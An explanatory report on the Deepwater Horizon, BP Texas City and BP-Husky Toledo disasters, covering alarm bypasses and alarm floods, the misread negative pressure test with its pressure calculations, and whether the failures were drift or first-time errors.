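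This bypass is easier to defend than the refinery's false signatures. The panel controlled the blowout preventer, and a needless shutdown might have cut its power just when the crew had to close the well. But the crew had entirely disabled a shutdown that happened too often, and left it that way for years. The contractor Halliburton had a cabin next to the drill floor with the same kind of protection. The man working there testified that he smelled gas and then lost his lights and power, which he attributed to gas entering the cabin. If he was right, the protection worked there on the night of the blowout.

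Transocean rejected the criticism of its alarms and maintained that the gas and fire alarm system was fully functioning, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Transocean criticizes USCG draft report on Deepwater Horizon*. The detectors automatically alerted the officer on the bridge, and a person then sounded the general alarm for the whole rig. Transocean argued that this was deliberate, because the Coast Guard forbids systems that sound the general alarm automatically. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, written for professional mariners, similarly argued that the inhibited detectors still worked, except that they did not set off the general alarm. It added that some of them were in places such as the welding shop, where smoke is normal.

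The events of 20 April support part of this defence. Gas alarms for the drill floor and the shale shaker house, where the crew cleaned returning mud, appeared on the bridge, so the inhibited setting does not explain why the officers failed to act on them. The U.S. Coast Guard found that the crew did not sound the general alarm after two detectors had gone off, although standard procedure required it. Transocean's investigation found that the general alarm was activated "in the explosions and fire", according to Marine Link's summary. Both accounts can be true if someone sounded it only after the first explosion.

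An earlier general alarm might have given some of the men a chance to leave. Six of the 11 who died were last known to be in the mud pump room or the shale shaker house, and one witness testified that gas alarms for both places came before the explosions. An officer on the bridge phoned the shaker house to warn the people there, but nobody answered. However, very little time passed between the first gas alarms and the first explosion.

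The bridge could also have shut down the engines, which were a possible source of ignition. When the engine control room called to ask what was happening, the officer on watch did not mention the gas alarms or suggest a shutdown. Transocean explained that rigs of this type do not stop their engines automatically because they need them to stay above the well, and a drifting rig could damage its connection to the well. Leaving the decision to the crew required them to know when to shut down, but the officer had not been trained in when to use the emergency shutdown and knew of no procedure that required it. The Coast Guard accepted that the crew would have had to weigh the danger of drifting, but concluded that an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine area.

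Some equipment was also broken. In September 2009 auditors working for BP found two gas detectors and seven fire detection devices out of order. The fire and gas panel in the drill shack showed several faults that made the system inoperable, and neither the driller nor the assistant driller on duty knew about them. The Portland Press Herald reported that Transocean pointed out that the Coast Guard had inspected the rig seven months before the accident and certified it as compliant, including its fire and gas detection. That inspection would have been around the time of the audit. The Coast Guard acknowledged that its examinations of foreign-flagged rigs were limited and that it had identified no safety concerns in 2008 or 2009.

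The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that Transocean had allowed the crew to inhibit or bypass gas alarms and automatic shutdowns, and that the company's failure to run an effective safety management system contributed to the disaster. The Coast Guard could not establish what ignited the gas, and the blowout preventer's panel is one of several possible sources. The five-year bypass is therefore good evidence of what the crew had come to accept, but much weaker evidence of what caused the explosion.

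The fire drills may also have taught people to treat alarms as routine. The crew held them on the same day and at the same time every week, and the drilling staff did not have to attend. The Coast Guard thought this repetition may have made the crew complacent.

### Too many alarms at Toledo

On 20 September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two BP employees. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called it the largest fatal incident at a refinery run by BP in the United States since Texas City. The trouble began the night before, when water accumulated in the units that handled naphtha, a light, flammable liquid. According to the Board's report, *Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Refinery* (2023), at about 6:09 p.m. liquid naphtha began to fill a drum that normally held only vapour. It overflowed through the vapour pipes into boilers and furnaces. More than 23,000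 pounds escaped during the accident, and the vapour ignited.

At Toledo, as at Texas City, liquid had filled a vessel and run into pipes meant for vapour. But the Toledo operators received more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, an average of one every 12 seconds. AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, quotes the Board's finding that people can respond to no more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes. At Toledo there were as many as 281 in one ten-minute period. Several board operators may have shared them, but even a handful of people could not have kept up. The Board found that the number of alarms distracted the operators and delayed their response to critical ones, according to Chemistry World.

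The harm was similar in one respect, since an operator who cannot pick out a critical alarm from hundreds of others is little better off than one whose alarm never sounds. At Texas City, though, the board operator had three fairly calm hours to act and no alarm that gave him a reason to. The Toledo operators knew that the refinery was in trouble but had too little time to work out which alarm mattered. A working second alarm might have saved the tower at Texas City, but at Toledo another alarm would have given the operators one more to sort through.

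The two problems can also make each other worse. On the Deepwater Horizon, false alarms annoyed the crew until someone silenced the alarms, and the Texas City crews got used to an alarm that came on in most startups. When a plant has too many alarms, operators have good reasons to acknowledge them without looking or to switch them off, and the plant may then end up with too few.

Naphtha had already filled the same vessel at Toledo in 2019. BP investigated but did not add safeguards to prevent a recurrence. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found in its final report, *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), that the refinery had not learned from that incident or from Texas City. The Board listed learning from incidents among the main safety issues, along with the alarm flood, the handling of abnormal situations and the prevention of liquid overflow.

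An interlock, a device that automatically stops a process when a measurement passes its limit, can prevent overflow without relying on an operator's attention. It can cut off the feed while the crew is still sorting through alarms. But it needs a reliable instrument, and an interlock that relied on the Texas City transmitter would have received the same falling reading as the board operator.

The Board also recommended that the refinery change how it manages alarms. The Ohio Refining Company, which received the recommendation, now measures alarm floods daily and monthly, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. It records every control console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, and staff must review each case and find a way to reduce the alarms before closing it.

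## How was a failed pressure test accepted as a pass on the Deepwater Horizon?

On the evening of 20 April 2010, a working gauge on the Deepwater Horizon showed 1,400 pounds per square inch (psi) in a pipe where the pressure should have been zero. The reading stayed there for more than an hour while the men in charge discussed it. They then decided that the well was sealed and carried on.

The fullest accounts of that decision are in the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) and the third volume of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's Macondo report. Investigators know the pressures in detail because a contractor's monitoring system sent them ashore until the first explosion. They know much less about the discussion, because several of the men who took part died that night, and Bob Kaluza and Don Vidrine, the two well site leaders who represented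 BP on the rig, declined to speak to the Commission's investigators. Much of what follows about their reasoning comes from notes that BP's own investigators took soon after the blowout.

### How the test works

The crew ran three kinds of pressure test on the well that day. In the early morning they checked the seal at the top of the steel casing. Before noon they ran a positive pressure test. They closed the blowout preventer, pumped fluid in beneath it until the pressure reached 2,700 psi, and saw no drop for 30 minutes, which showed that the casing could hold pressure in. But a plug sat above the cement at the bottom, so the extra pressure never reached the cement. Only the negative pressure test could show whether the cement would keep oil and gas out.

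A negative pressure test reduces the weight of the fluid in the well to what it will be after the rig has left, while the crew can still reverse the change. The crew lowers the drill pipe into the well and pumps seawater through it. The seawater pushes the heavier mud up into the riser, the wide pipe that connects the seabed to the rig. The crew then closes the annular preventer, a rubber ring in the blowout preventer that seals around the drill pipe, so that the fluid in the riser no longer weighs on the well below.

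Some pressure is still trapped in the well. The crew bleeds it off by opening a valve at the top of the drill pipe and letting fluid out until the pressure falls to zero. Then they either shut the valve and watch the pressure or leave it open and watch for flow. If the well is sealed, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows. If the pressure climbs or the flow continues, fluid is entering the well. The crew can then open the annular preventer to put the weight of the mud back on the well.

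A crew can also take the readings from the kill line, a narrow pipe that runs from the rig to the blowout preventer. BP's early plans for Macondo used only this line. But filling it with seawater would have lowered the pressure by only 1,844 psi, while the planned abandonment would lower it by 2,371 psi. BP therefore had the crew also fill the upper part of the well with seawater through a drill pipe that reached down to 8,367 feet, which gave them one gauge on the drill pipe and another on the kill line.

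### What the gauges should have read

The pressure at the bottom of a column of liquid depends on the liquid's density and the column's height. In oilfield units, the pressure in psi is 0.052 times the density in pounds per gallon times the height in feet. (The 0.052 only converts the units.) When two columns stand side by side and connect at the bottom, the heavier one pushes the lighter one up, and the push depends on the difference in density:

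pressure difference = 0.052 × density difference × height

When the crew stopped pumping, the drill pipe should have contained only seawater, at 8.55 pounds per gallon. The riser around it should have contained 3,746 feet of mud, at 14.2 pounds per gallon, and below that 1,255 feet of spacer, at 16. Spacer is a fluid that keeps mud and seawater from mixing. Below the blowout preventer, 5,001 feet down, there should have been seawater both inside and outside the drill pipe, which cancels out. Using these figures from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the push on the drill pipe comes to:

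- from the mud, 0.052 × (14.2 − 8.55) × 3,746 = 1,101 psi
- from the spacer, 0.052 × (16 − 8.55) × 1,255 = 486 psi
- in total, 1,587 psi, or about 1,600

With mud at 14.5 pounds per gallon, the total would be about 60 psi higher. A reading near 1,600 psi would have been harmless, because it is only the pressure the crew traps by closing the annular preventer and then bleeds off.

The same formula shows why the two gauges should have agreed. The drill pipe and the kill line were both full of seawater, and both opened into the same closed space. The Commission's investigators compare them to two straws in a glass of water. If the gauges disagree, either one line is blocked or something heavier than seawater lies between the two openings. Each foot of spacer between the blowout preventer and the end of the drill pipe would raise the drill pipe's reading above the kill line's by 0.052 × 7.45,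 or about 0.39 psi.

### An unusual spacer

After the mud cracked the rock at Macondo in early April, BP ordered two batches of thick material for plugging any further cracks. The spacer was made from these batches, which had gone unused. Federal law would have required BP to treat them as hazardous waste and ship them ashore, but BP could dump them in the sea as drilling fluid if the crew first pumped them through the well. The crew therefore pumped about 450 barrels of the mixture, when 200 barrels of spacer would normally be enough.

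M-I SWACO, the drilling fluids contractor, had warned BP that the material might set in narrow passages. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found no evidence that anyone in the industry had used or tested such a spacer before. BP's investigators also found no record of a test, although a BP well site leader recalled hearing of one.

The spacer was also almost twice as dense as the seawater that was supposed to push it upward, so some of it probably sank. The crew pumped less seawater than they thought, because the contractor's procedure assumed that each pump stroke delivered 96.1 percent of its theoretical volume when the real figure was about 90 percent. BP later calculated that the spacer cleared the annular preventer by 12 feet, provided none of it sank. Transocean calculated that about 100 barrels stayed below the blowout preventer.

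### The afternoon of 20 April

The crew closed the annular preventer at 4:53 p.m. The drill pipe pressure was 2,325 psi, about 700 psi higher than it should have been. Nobody in the drill shack seems to have calculated the expected pressure, so they had nothing to compare the reading with.

They bled the drill pipe to 1,250 psi, to match the kill line, and opened the valve that connected the kill line to the well. The two readings should have stayed equal, but the drill pipe rose to about 1,400 psi and the kill line fell to 645 psi. By the formula above, this 755 psi gap corresponds to about 1,950 feet of spacer below the blowout preventer. John Smith, an independent expert who reviewed the data, made a similar estimate, placing spacer at least 1,830 feet below the seabed.

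The crew went ahead with the test, although they could have opened the annular preventer, pumped more seawater until all the spacer was in the riser, and started again. This would have taken some time but removed the main source of confusion.

| Time | What the crew did | Drill pipe pressure | Fluid released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:58 p.m. | Bled the drill pipe, then shut it | Fell to 260 psi, rose to 1,262 | Probably 23 barrels or more |
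| 5:26 p.m. | Tightened the annular preventer and bled the drill pipe again | Fell to 0, rose to at least 773 | 15 barrels |
| 5:53 p.m. | Bled the well through the kill line | Fell almost to 0, rose to 1,400 | 3 to 15 barrels |
| After 6:40 p.m. | Bled the kill line and watched it for 30 minutes | Stayed at 1,400 | Less than 1 barrel |

The volume of fluid that came back was as strong a sign as the pressure that the well was not sealed. A sealed well full of liquid releases very little fluid when its pressure drops, because liquids barely compress. That morning, the crew had needed only about 6.5 barrels to raise the pressure from zero to 2,500 psi. At 5:26 they should have got back three to five barrels, but they got 15. Nobody had calculated the expected volume beforehand either, and witnesses disagree about how much came out at the other times.

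At about 5:10 the crew found a harmless explanation for the pressure that was partly true. The fluid level in the riser was falling because spacer was leaking down past the annular preventer into the well, which could have pushed the pressure up. Jimmy Harrell, the senior Transocean manager on the rig, told the crew to tighten the preventer. They topped up the riser with 20 to 25 barrels of mud, and the level held steady.

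Tightening the preventer fixed the leak, but the pressure in the drill pipe still came back. According to the Commission's investigators, only failed cement could then explain both the rising pressure and the extra fluid. The final pressure, 1,400 psi, was about what the reservoir would have produced at the rig with no cement in the well.

### Why the kill line showed nothing

Vidrine, who was taking over from Kaluza at the 6 p.m. shift change, insisted on repeating the test on the kill line, where BP had told the regulator in its permit that it would run the test. The Commission's investigators doubted that the permit was his only reason, since the crew had already departed from it in other ways, and they thought that the drill pipe readings had worried him. The crew made sure that the kill line was full, bled its pressure to zero and, from about 7:15, watched it for 30 minutes. Nothing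 flowed, which on its own would have been a pass.

Meanwhile the pressure on the drill pipe was still 1,400 psi. Heavy spacer could account for much of the difference, but not quite all. Even if spacer had filled the whole 3,370 feet or so between the blowout preventer and the end of the drill pipe, it would have held back only about 1,300 psi. The most likely cause of the remaining difference is that spacer had entered the kill line, which was just over 3 inches wide, and partly clogged it. Smith calculated that a clog would have had to absorb only 100 to 200 psi to stop the flow.

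Alternatively, someone may have left a valve closed, leftover mud may have blocked the line, or gas may have frozen into an icy solid called a hydrate. Each explanation has a weakness. A closed valve, for instance, would mean that the crew had shut it only minutes after using it and then forgotten.

The exact cause hardly mattered for the decision that evening. A sealed well would produce a zero reading on the kill line, but so would a blocked line. The pressure that kept returning to the drill pipe, along with too much fluid, had no harmless explanation. The crew had two conflicting gauge readings and believed the one that matched their expectations. Moving to the kill line had also made the test conform to the permit, which may have made the result more convincing.

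### The bladder effect

Jason Anderson, the Transocean toolpusher who supervised the drilling crew on the night shift, offered an explanation for the 1,400 psi. According to Lee Lambert, a BP trainee who was there, Anderson said that the heavy fluid in the riser was pressing down on the annular preventer, which passed the pressure into the well and up the drill pipe. People on the rig called this the bladder effect. Anderson reportedly told the well site leaders that it "happens all the time", and the driller, Dewey Revette, agreed that he had seen it.

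Every industry expert the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill consulted said that the effect described in this explanation does not exist. The explanation does have some physical basis. Once the crew had bled the drill pipe pressure to zero, the fluid above the preventer pressed down about 1,600 psi harder than the seawater below pressed up, and rubber gives slightly under pressure.

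The evidence the crew had also contradicted this explanation. A squeezed rubber ring might raise the pressure once, but bleeding off would then release it. For the pressure to return, something had to replace the fluid that had left. Leaking spacer could have done this before the crew tightened the preventer, but the level in the riser stopped falling afterwards, which indicated that the leak had stopped. If the ring had been squeezing the fluid below it, the pressure should also have appeared on the kill line, which opened into the same space.

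Kaluza still believed in the bladder effect a week later and described the test results as "rock solid". He wrote to BP managers that the preventer could let pressure build up below it without letting anything flow. But fluid had flowed every time the crew bled the well, and by most accounts there was far too much of it.

### Why they accepted it

One reason is that nobody had written down what counted as a pass. Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the test, and Transocean did not train its crews to run or interpret it. The industry had no common practice either. One expert told investigators that he had to look in a textbook to find a description of the test. BP's engineers were still changing the abandonment plan in the last few days, and an early draft left out the test until a well site leader told them to add it.

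The most detailed instructions came from Leo Lindner, an M-I SWACO fluids specialist, who wrote them that day to tell the crew how much fluid to pump. For the test itself, he wrote only that they should conduct it, with no expected pressures and no instructions for odd readings. "We didn't talk about what if the negative test fails," Kaluza told BP's investigators. Mark Hafle, a BP engineer in Houston, spoke to Kaluza that afternoon and got the impression that he was unclear about the procedure, but they seem to have ended the call without settling it.

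Kaluza, Vidrine and one of the BP engineers who planned the work all later described a pass as the absence of flow. The kill line met that standard. The test would have failed under a rule that also required pressure to stay at zero on every line open to the well.

Still, the missing procedure explains only part of the mistake. The test is simple in principle, as the crew reduces the pressure in the well and sees whether anything flows in. The Commission's investigators found it inconsistent for Transocean to argue that its drillers could not be expected to interpret this test, because the company expected the same men to recognise a kick during drilling, when far more is going on. The men also saw that the 1,400 psi reading needed explaining, but without written criteria they could decide for themselves what counted as an explanation.

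Anderson's reputation made his explanation easier to accept. His last appraisal described him as a recognised leader on the rig who consistently made good decisions. Kaluza told BP's investigators that if Anderson had seen the effect so many times, it must be real. Lambert asked about it, accepted the answer, and decided only after the blowout that it made no sense. Vidrine said he kept returning to the reading for so long that the crew found it funny. By industry practice, the well site leader makes the final decision on a test. The investigators concluded that the group had decided together, and that its wish to agree had probably blurred who was responsible.

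Almost all of this comes from BP's employees, and Transocean challenged their accounts. But the three BP witnesses agree with one another, and the Commission's investigators had found nothing that contradicted them.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board puts more weight on what the men expected. It describes their reasoning as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and discount evidence against it. They had brought the well back under control several times since drilling began. The cementing crew had reported that the job went well, and the positive pressure test had passed that morning. Vidrine remembered taking part in about 50 negative pressure tests and did not know of one that had failed. A supervisor on the rig later testified that by then the workers felt the well was finished and were thinking about the next job.

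The Board also warns against hindsight. Later reports called the readings obvious, but the investigators had months to model the well and knew it had blown out. This is a fair defence of how the crew handled the first reading, 2,325 psi, which looked wrong only to someone who had calculated the expected pressure. It is a much weaker defence for the 1,400 psi reading, which the crew had already recognised as a problem.

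The Board also considered fatigue and distraction but could not rule them out or show that they mattered. Transocean had moved its North American rigs to 21-day tours the previous October, and visiting executives touring the rig crowded into the drill shack during the test. The shift change was probably a more direct problem. Kaluza and Vidrine did not notice the gaps in their understanding of the test when they talked, and Vidrine later said he would probably have acted differently if he had known what Kaluza knew.

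### The call to shore

Someone who had not spent the afternoon in the drill shack might have broken the consensus. BP's engineers in Houston routinely answered questions from the rig, and the well site leaders had called them the day before about a problem with the cementing equipment. John Guide, who managed the well from Houston, later said he would have expected a call about these pressures.

Neither company required the rig crew to call about the test. Their managers expected people on the rig to call if they needed help or felt uncomfortable. One BP engineer recalled that the plan was to contact Guide if the test was unsuccessful. That plan was of little use if the crew misread a failed test as a pass, because they would see no reason to call.

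Vidrine spoke to Hafle in Houston by telephone at 8:52 p.m., after the decision had been made and about an hour after the test ended. He said that there had been trouble with the test and that it was resolved. According to BP's notes, he may have called it "squirrelly" and reasoned that if there had been a kick, they would have seen it. Accounts differ on whether he mentioned the 1,400 psi. Hafle had the rig's data on his screen and could have looked up the recorded pressures. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found no evidence that anyone ashore discussed the test further.

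BP estimated that the fluid in the well became too light to hold back the reservoir at 8:52 p.m., and Transocean estimated 8:50. Oil and gas began to enter the well at about the time the two men were talking.

### The last hour

The crew had another chance to catch the leak as they replaced the mud in the riser with seawater. The drill pipe pressure should have fallen steadily because seawater is lighter than mud, but at 9:01 p.m. it began to rise. At 9:08 the crew stopped the pumps, and fluid kept coming out of the well for about a minute longer than usual. Over the next six minutes, with the pumps off, the pressure rose another 250 psi.

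The crew was making these signs harder to see. They moved fluid between several tanks at once, which made it hard to compare the flow into the well with the flow out. From about 9:10 they sent the returning fluid overboard, bypassing the tanks, the gas sensors and one of the two flow meters. The mudlogger, a contractor who monitored the well's data, had checked a camera and seen no flow.

By 9:30 Revette and Anderson had noticed that the pressures on the drill pipe and the kill line differed again, and they shut down the pumps. The pressure rose by 550 psi. Revette had a man bleed it off, and it rose again by 600 psi. They apparently did not look directly at the well to see whether it was flowing, which is the most basic check for a kick. Less than two hours after the test, the crew was again bleeding off pressure that kept returning and looking for a cause other than oil and gas, which they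 had less reason to suspect because they had accepted the test.

Transocean had a similar near miss on another rig, the Sedco 711, in December 2009. Oil and gas entered the well and reached the rig before the crew noticed. The crew closed the well in time and nothing ignited. The Commission's investigators concluded that Transocean had not passed on the lessons to the crew of the Deepwater Horizon.

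### Had crews misread the test before?

Anderson said the effect happened all the time. If he had often seen pressure return, crews may have been explaining it away for years. He may have seen harmless pressure, such as the trapped pressure that a heavy spacer produces, and misnamed it. He may also have seen leaks in wells that held for other reasons. Or he may only have meant to reassure two worried colleagues.

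The record of earlier tests does not show a habit of misreading them. Vidrine's 50 tests without a failure are little evidence that he could recognise one. If all 50 wells were sealed, a crew that passed every test without looking at the gauges would have had the same record. Someone who has never seen a failure also doesn't know what one looks like and has good reason to expect another pass. The misreading on 20 April may well have been the first that mattered, and the men who made it had no experience that prepared them for a failed test.

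Crews certainly had a habit of running the negative pressure test loosely. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports at least six different procedures for it on the Deepwater Horizon between August 2007 and April 2010. Another Transocean rig, the Marianas, had run the previous test at Macondo, with a light oil instead of seawater and on the kill line instead of the drill pipe.

On two earlier wells, Kodiak II and Tiber, the Deepwater Horizon's crew had used a pressure-test method that Anderson devised with Murry Sepulvado, a BP well site leader. Because the method used the drill pipe, the crew began there on 20 April although the permit named the kill line. Randy Ezell, a senior Transocean supervisor, remembered a laminated copy of the method in the drill shack, but Sepulvado did not. The method gave no pressures or volumes for a particular well. Sepulvado told investigators that the expected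 volumes should always be calculated in advance, so the practice was known at BP, but whether it was followed depended on who was on the rig.

The crew had a familiar way of setting up the test but almost no practice in recognising a bad result. Recorded pressures from the earlier wells would be the best evidence on whether Anderson had really seen the effect before. If the records showed that pressure returned after the crew bled it off, and that the crew moved on anyway, the case that they habitually misread the test would be much stronger.

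### What US rules now require

In April 2010 the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, did not require a negative pressure test. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, an interim rule that October required companies to run the test on the main inner strings of casing, include the procedure and passing criteria in their permit applications, and make the results available to inspectors.

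The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which took over as regulator, then narrowed the requirement. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2012) requires the test only on wells with a blowout preventer on the seabed or a system that hangs the casing there. Macondo would still have qualified. The rule also requires a mechanical barrier in addition to cement in the final string of casing, and two barriers in place before a crew removes the blowout preventer. The mechanical barrier would have given the Macondo crew something besides the cement to rely on. The two-barrier requirement might not have helped, because the blowout preventer was still in place when the well blew out.

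BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2016) brought the requirements for equipment and well work together in one part of the regulations. A copy that CustomsMobile checked on 13 February 2026 still lists a section on pressure testing casing and liners.

Later that month the regulator proposed changes to its 2023 revision of the well control rules. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) presents them as clarifications of reporting and recordkeeping. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*, companies would get 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a failed blowout preventer, and would have to submit their independent inspectors' qualifications only if BSEE asked. Neither change concerns how a crew runs or judges a negative pressure test.

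## Were these failures drift, and would following the written procedures have been enough?

Some of the failures at Texas City and Macondo had built up over years, and others happened for the first time on the day of the accident. Four questions help to tell them apart. Did a written rule cover the task? Had people broken it repeatedly? Did supervisors tolerate the violations? Had past success made them seem safe?

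If the answer to all four questions is yes, the failure is drift. People cannot drift from a rule that doesn't exist, and if the rule is wrong, whoever wrote it shares the blame. Some equipment is dangerous from its first day, so drift did not create the danger. A single departure from a sound rule is an ordinary error.

| Failure | Written rule? | Broken repeatedly? | Tolerated by supervisors? | Past success made it seem safe? | Outcome |
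|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfilling the tower | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly by not looking | Yes | Drift |
| Venting the tower through the chain valve | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Drift |
| Leaving the second alarm broken and signing for checks nobody did | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Drift |
| Putting trailers near the unit before anyone approved a hazard review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Drift |
| Calibrating the level transmitter for the wrong liquid | Out of date | No | Unknown | Unknown | Missing or wrong rule |
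| Keeping the tower's outlet shut for three hours | Yes | No known precedent | No | No | First-time error |
| Having no automatic cut-off for a high level | No | – | – | – | Original design |
| Keeping a blowdown drum that vented to the open air | Yes, but later than the drum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Original design, then drift |
| Silencing gas alarms and bypassing a shutdown on the rig | Unclear | Yes | Yes, by one witness's account | Probably | Probably drift |
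| Accepting the failed pressure test | No criteria for a pass | No record of it | BP's representatives shared the decision | Yes | Missing rule and first-time error |

Overfilling the tower is the clearest case, though the evidence that supervisors tolerated it is weaker than the rest. Engineers and supervisors said they did not know about it, but one acting supervisor may have done it himself. BP's *Fatal Accident Investigation Report*, an interim account from May 2005, describes the man who filled the tower that night as a technician acting as shift supervisor, while the Board calls him the lead operator.

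The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that staff had reported the second high-level alarm as faulty several times in the two years before it failed to sound that night. Maintenance workers said they never completed the repairs, yet the records showed several closed work orders, one with no labour or materials charged to it. BP allowed maintenance staff to close an order before finishing the work.

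The transmitter was calibrated wrongly, but a careful technician could have made the same mistake. The instrument's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower belonged to a different process, and nobody had updated it after the conversion to raffinate in 1985. Technicians also did not normally receive the sheet, because it was in an engineer's office.

Managers repeatedly chose to keep the blowdown drum, although it was a poor design. Amoco's safety standard on such drums dates from 1977, about two decades after this one was built. BP managers argued that replacing the drum in 1997 did not require a change to a flare because it was only a "replacement in kind", but the standard contained no such exemption. In the 15 years before the explosion, managers turned down several proposals to remove drums of this type, mainly because of cost. In 2002 engineers designing a flare line for a neighbouring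 unit asked whether to make it large enough to serve the raffinate splitter's unit as well. The refinery manager kept to the original project, which allowed a smaller line and saved $150,000.

The misread pressure test clearly meets only the last of the four conditions. The bypassed shutdown on the rig's control panel is a better candidate for drift because, by one crew member's account, it lasted five years. However, it is harder to say which written rule it broke.

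### Would the startup procedure have prevented the explosion?

BP accepted in its interim report that the startup procedure was out of date, but concluded that the explosion would not have happened if the crew had followed it or if someone had intervened earlier. EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reports that the company kept this position in its final report in December. Its investigators also wrote there that the reasons for the staff's behaviour had been "many years in the making". They found no evidence that anyone had knowingly put others at risk, and they described a refinery where people accepted much higher risks than at similar sites.

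The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) argued that managers had undermined the procedure by certifying it every year when it was outdated and incomplete, and by accepting departures from it. The Board approved its report by five votes to none and attributed the Texas City disaster to failings at every level of BP.

BP was right that the tower would not have filled if the crew had set the outlet valve to automatic at 50 percent, because the valve would have opened as the liquid rose. The transmitter was badly calibrated but would have been accurate enough. It read 78 percent when fully covered by hot raffinate, so a reading of 50 percent would have meant that liquid covered about 64 percent of its 5-foot span (50 ÷ 78). The tower would have held about 7.2 feet of liquid instead of the intended 6.5, a harmless error.

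However, the crew could not sensibly have followed the whole procedure. According to BP, there were two versions, one for startups after major maintenance and one for startups after a temporary outage. BP's investigators thought that the first applied. They reported that the supervisor gave it to the outside operators, while the board operator printed the second and barely used it. (In the Board's account, the supervisor did not hand out a procedure.)

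Under the first version, the crew was also supposed to test the tower for leaks with nitrogen at 50 pounds per square inch. The relief valves had opened at 40 to 42 since 2003, so the crew tested at 22.5 instead. BP listed this as a departure from procedure, while acknowledging that the written figure was wrong. The crew was also supposed to vent gas through a low-pressure system, but its control valve had failed a check the day before. They used the chain valve, as earlier crews had.

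The U.S. Chemical Safety Board points out that BP's own rules did not allow a startup with that control valve out of order. So a crew that obeyed every rule would not have started the tower that day. This supports BP's claim in a broader sense, but it also makes managers responsible, because they had to make sure the repairs and the pre-startup safety review were done.

BP's interim report largely confirms the Board's criticism of the procedure. Staff last updated the procedure in October 2003, months after BP reset the relief valves, but left out the new settings. In early March 2005, a few weeks before the explosion, the superintendent certified that all the unit's procedures were current and accurate.

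The Board's explanation of why operators ignored the procedure is less certain, because the operators said instead that they were protecting the furnace. The lack of advice on the swings in level probably mattered more than the outdated relief valve settings. One of the 19 startups stayed within both the transmitter's range and the pressure limit, which suggests that crews could keep the level lower than they usually did, though staying within the range is easier than holding the level at 50 percent.

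BP and the Board were partly answering different questions. BP asked which actions would have prevented this explosion, and the Board asked why people had acted as they did. The Board quotes the safety expert Trevor Kletz, who said that blaming accidents on human failing is like blaming falls on gravity, which is true but doesn't help prevent them.

### Where following the rules would not have been enough

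According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the Center for Chemical Process Safety ranks written procedures as the least reliable safeguard because they depend on people making the right decision in time, perhaps while tired or busy. Emergency shutdown systems rank higher, and keeping less hazardous material on site ranks higher still. BP seems to have drawn a similar lesson. Its investigators recommended better supervision and procedures, but also a very-high-level alarm for the tower and a flow indicator on the relief line, which would start corrective action automatically.

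The need for this became clearer in December 2005, nine months after the explosion, when a crew at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled another distillation tower during a startup. The crew had the example of Texas City to warn them, but the outlet valve was closed, and a newly installed level transmitter had failed and misled them. Liquid got into the fuel gas system, and flames shot out of two furnaces.

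The alarm on the Texas City blowdown drum shows how a routine check can hide a fault. The alarm depended on a float that rose with the liquid. Technicians tested it every six months, usually by pushing the float up with a metal rod, which was also the written method for similar alarms. This tested whether the alarm worked when somebody lifted the float, but not whether the liquid could lift it. After the explosion, investigators found that the float had a hole in it and was full of fluid, so it probably could not have risen properly with the liquid. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the hole had probably formed before the accident. Testing the alarm by raising the liquid level, as the manufacturer recommended, would have exposed the fault.

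The rules for trailers were also too weak. They required an analysis for any trailer within 350 feet of a process unit but did not forbid placing one there. In 2004 nobody on the team that reviewed the first trailer knew how to do the analysis, so they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. Skipping the analysis was drift, but a proper analysis might have approved the same location. According to BP, a study in 2002 had found a trailer in the same area acceptable. The Board later compared the damage from the explosion with the criteria that BP and the wider industry used, and found that both underestimated the danger to people inside trailers.

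### Hopkins on why nobody corrected the habits

In *Failure to Learn* (2008), one of his books on the two accidents, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins attributes the Texas City accident less to the operators than to how BP was organised. The refineries had considerable independence, safety specialists had little power over them, and managers' bonuses depended far more on costs and personal injuries than on the risk of a major accident. Hopkins argues that this left BP unable to learn from earlier accidents, including its own.

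In 2000 BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland had a large fire and two other serious incidents, and the chief executive told staff that the company would learn from them. In 2004 three senior BP engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published an article on the lessons. They warned that injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of a major accident, and that pressure to cut costs had discouraged people at Grangemouth from asking the right questions. That manager therefore understood the problem a year before the explosion at Texas City. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that many managers, including executives, knew little about the lessons of Grangemouth. Personal injury figures at Texas City were improving, and executives thought that safety was heading in the right direction.

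Hopkins's account is better at explaining why nobody corrected the crews than how their habits began. Operators had their own reason to fill the tower high, and they might have done so even in a company with a better structure, though such a company would have been more likely to notice.

In *Disastrous Decisions* (2012), about Macondo, Hopkins argues that each safeguard made people less careful about the others. Engineers could worry less about the cement because a pressure test would follow. The crew expected the test to pass because the cement job had reportedly gone well, and after the test they had less reason to watch for oil and gas. This account fits the events of 20 April better than drift does, because people can come to rely too heavily on other safeguards in a single day, without any history of broken rules.

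Hopkins also thinks that the men on the rig had come to see warning signs as normal, and that confirmation bias and a wish to agree affected them. The evidence for confirmation bias and the wish to agree is stronger, since the record of earlier tests shows no habit of treating warning signs as normal.

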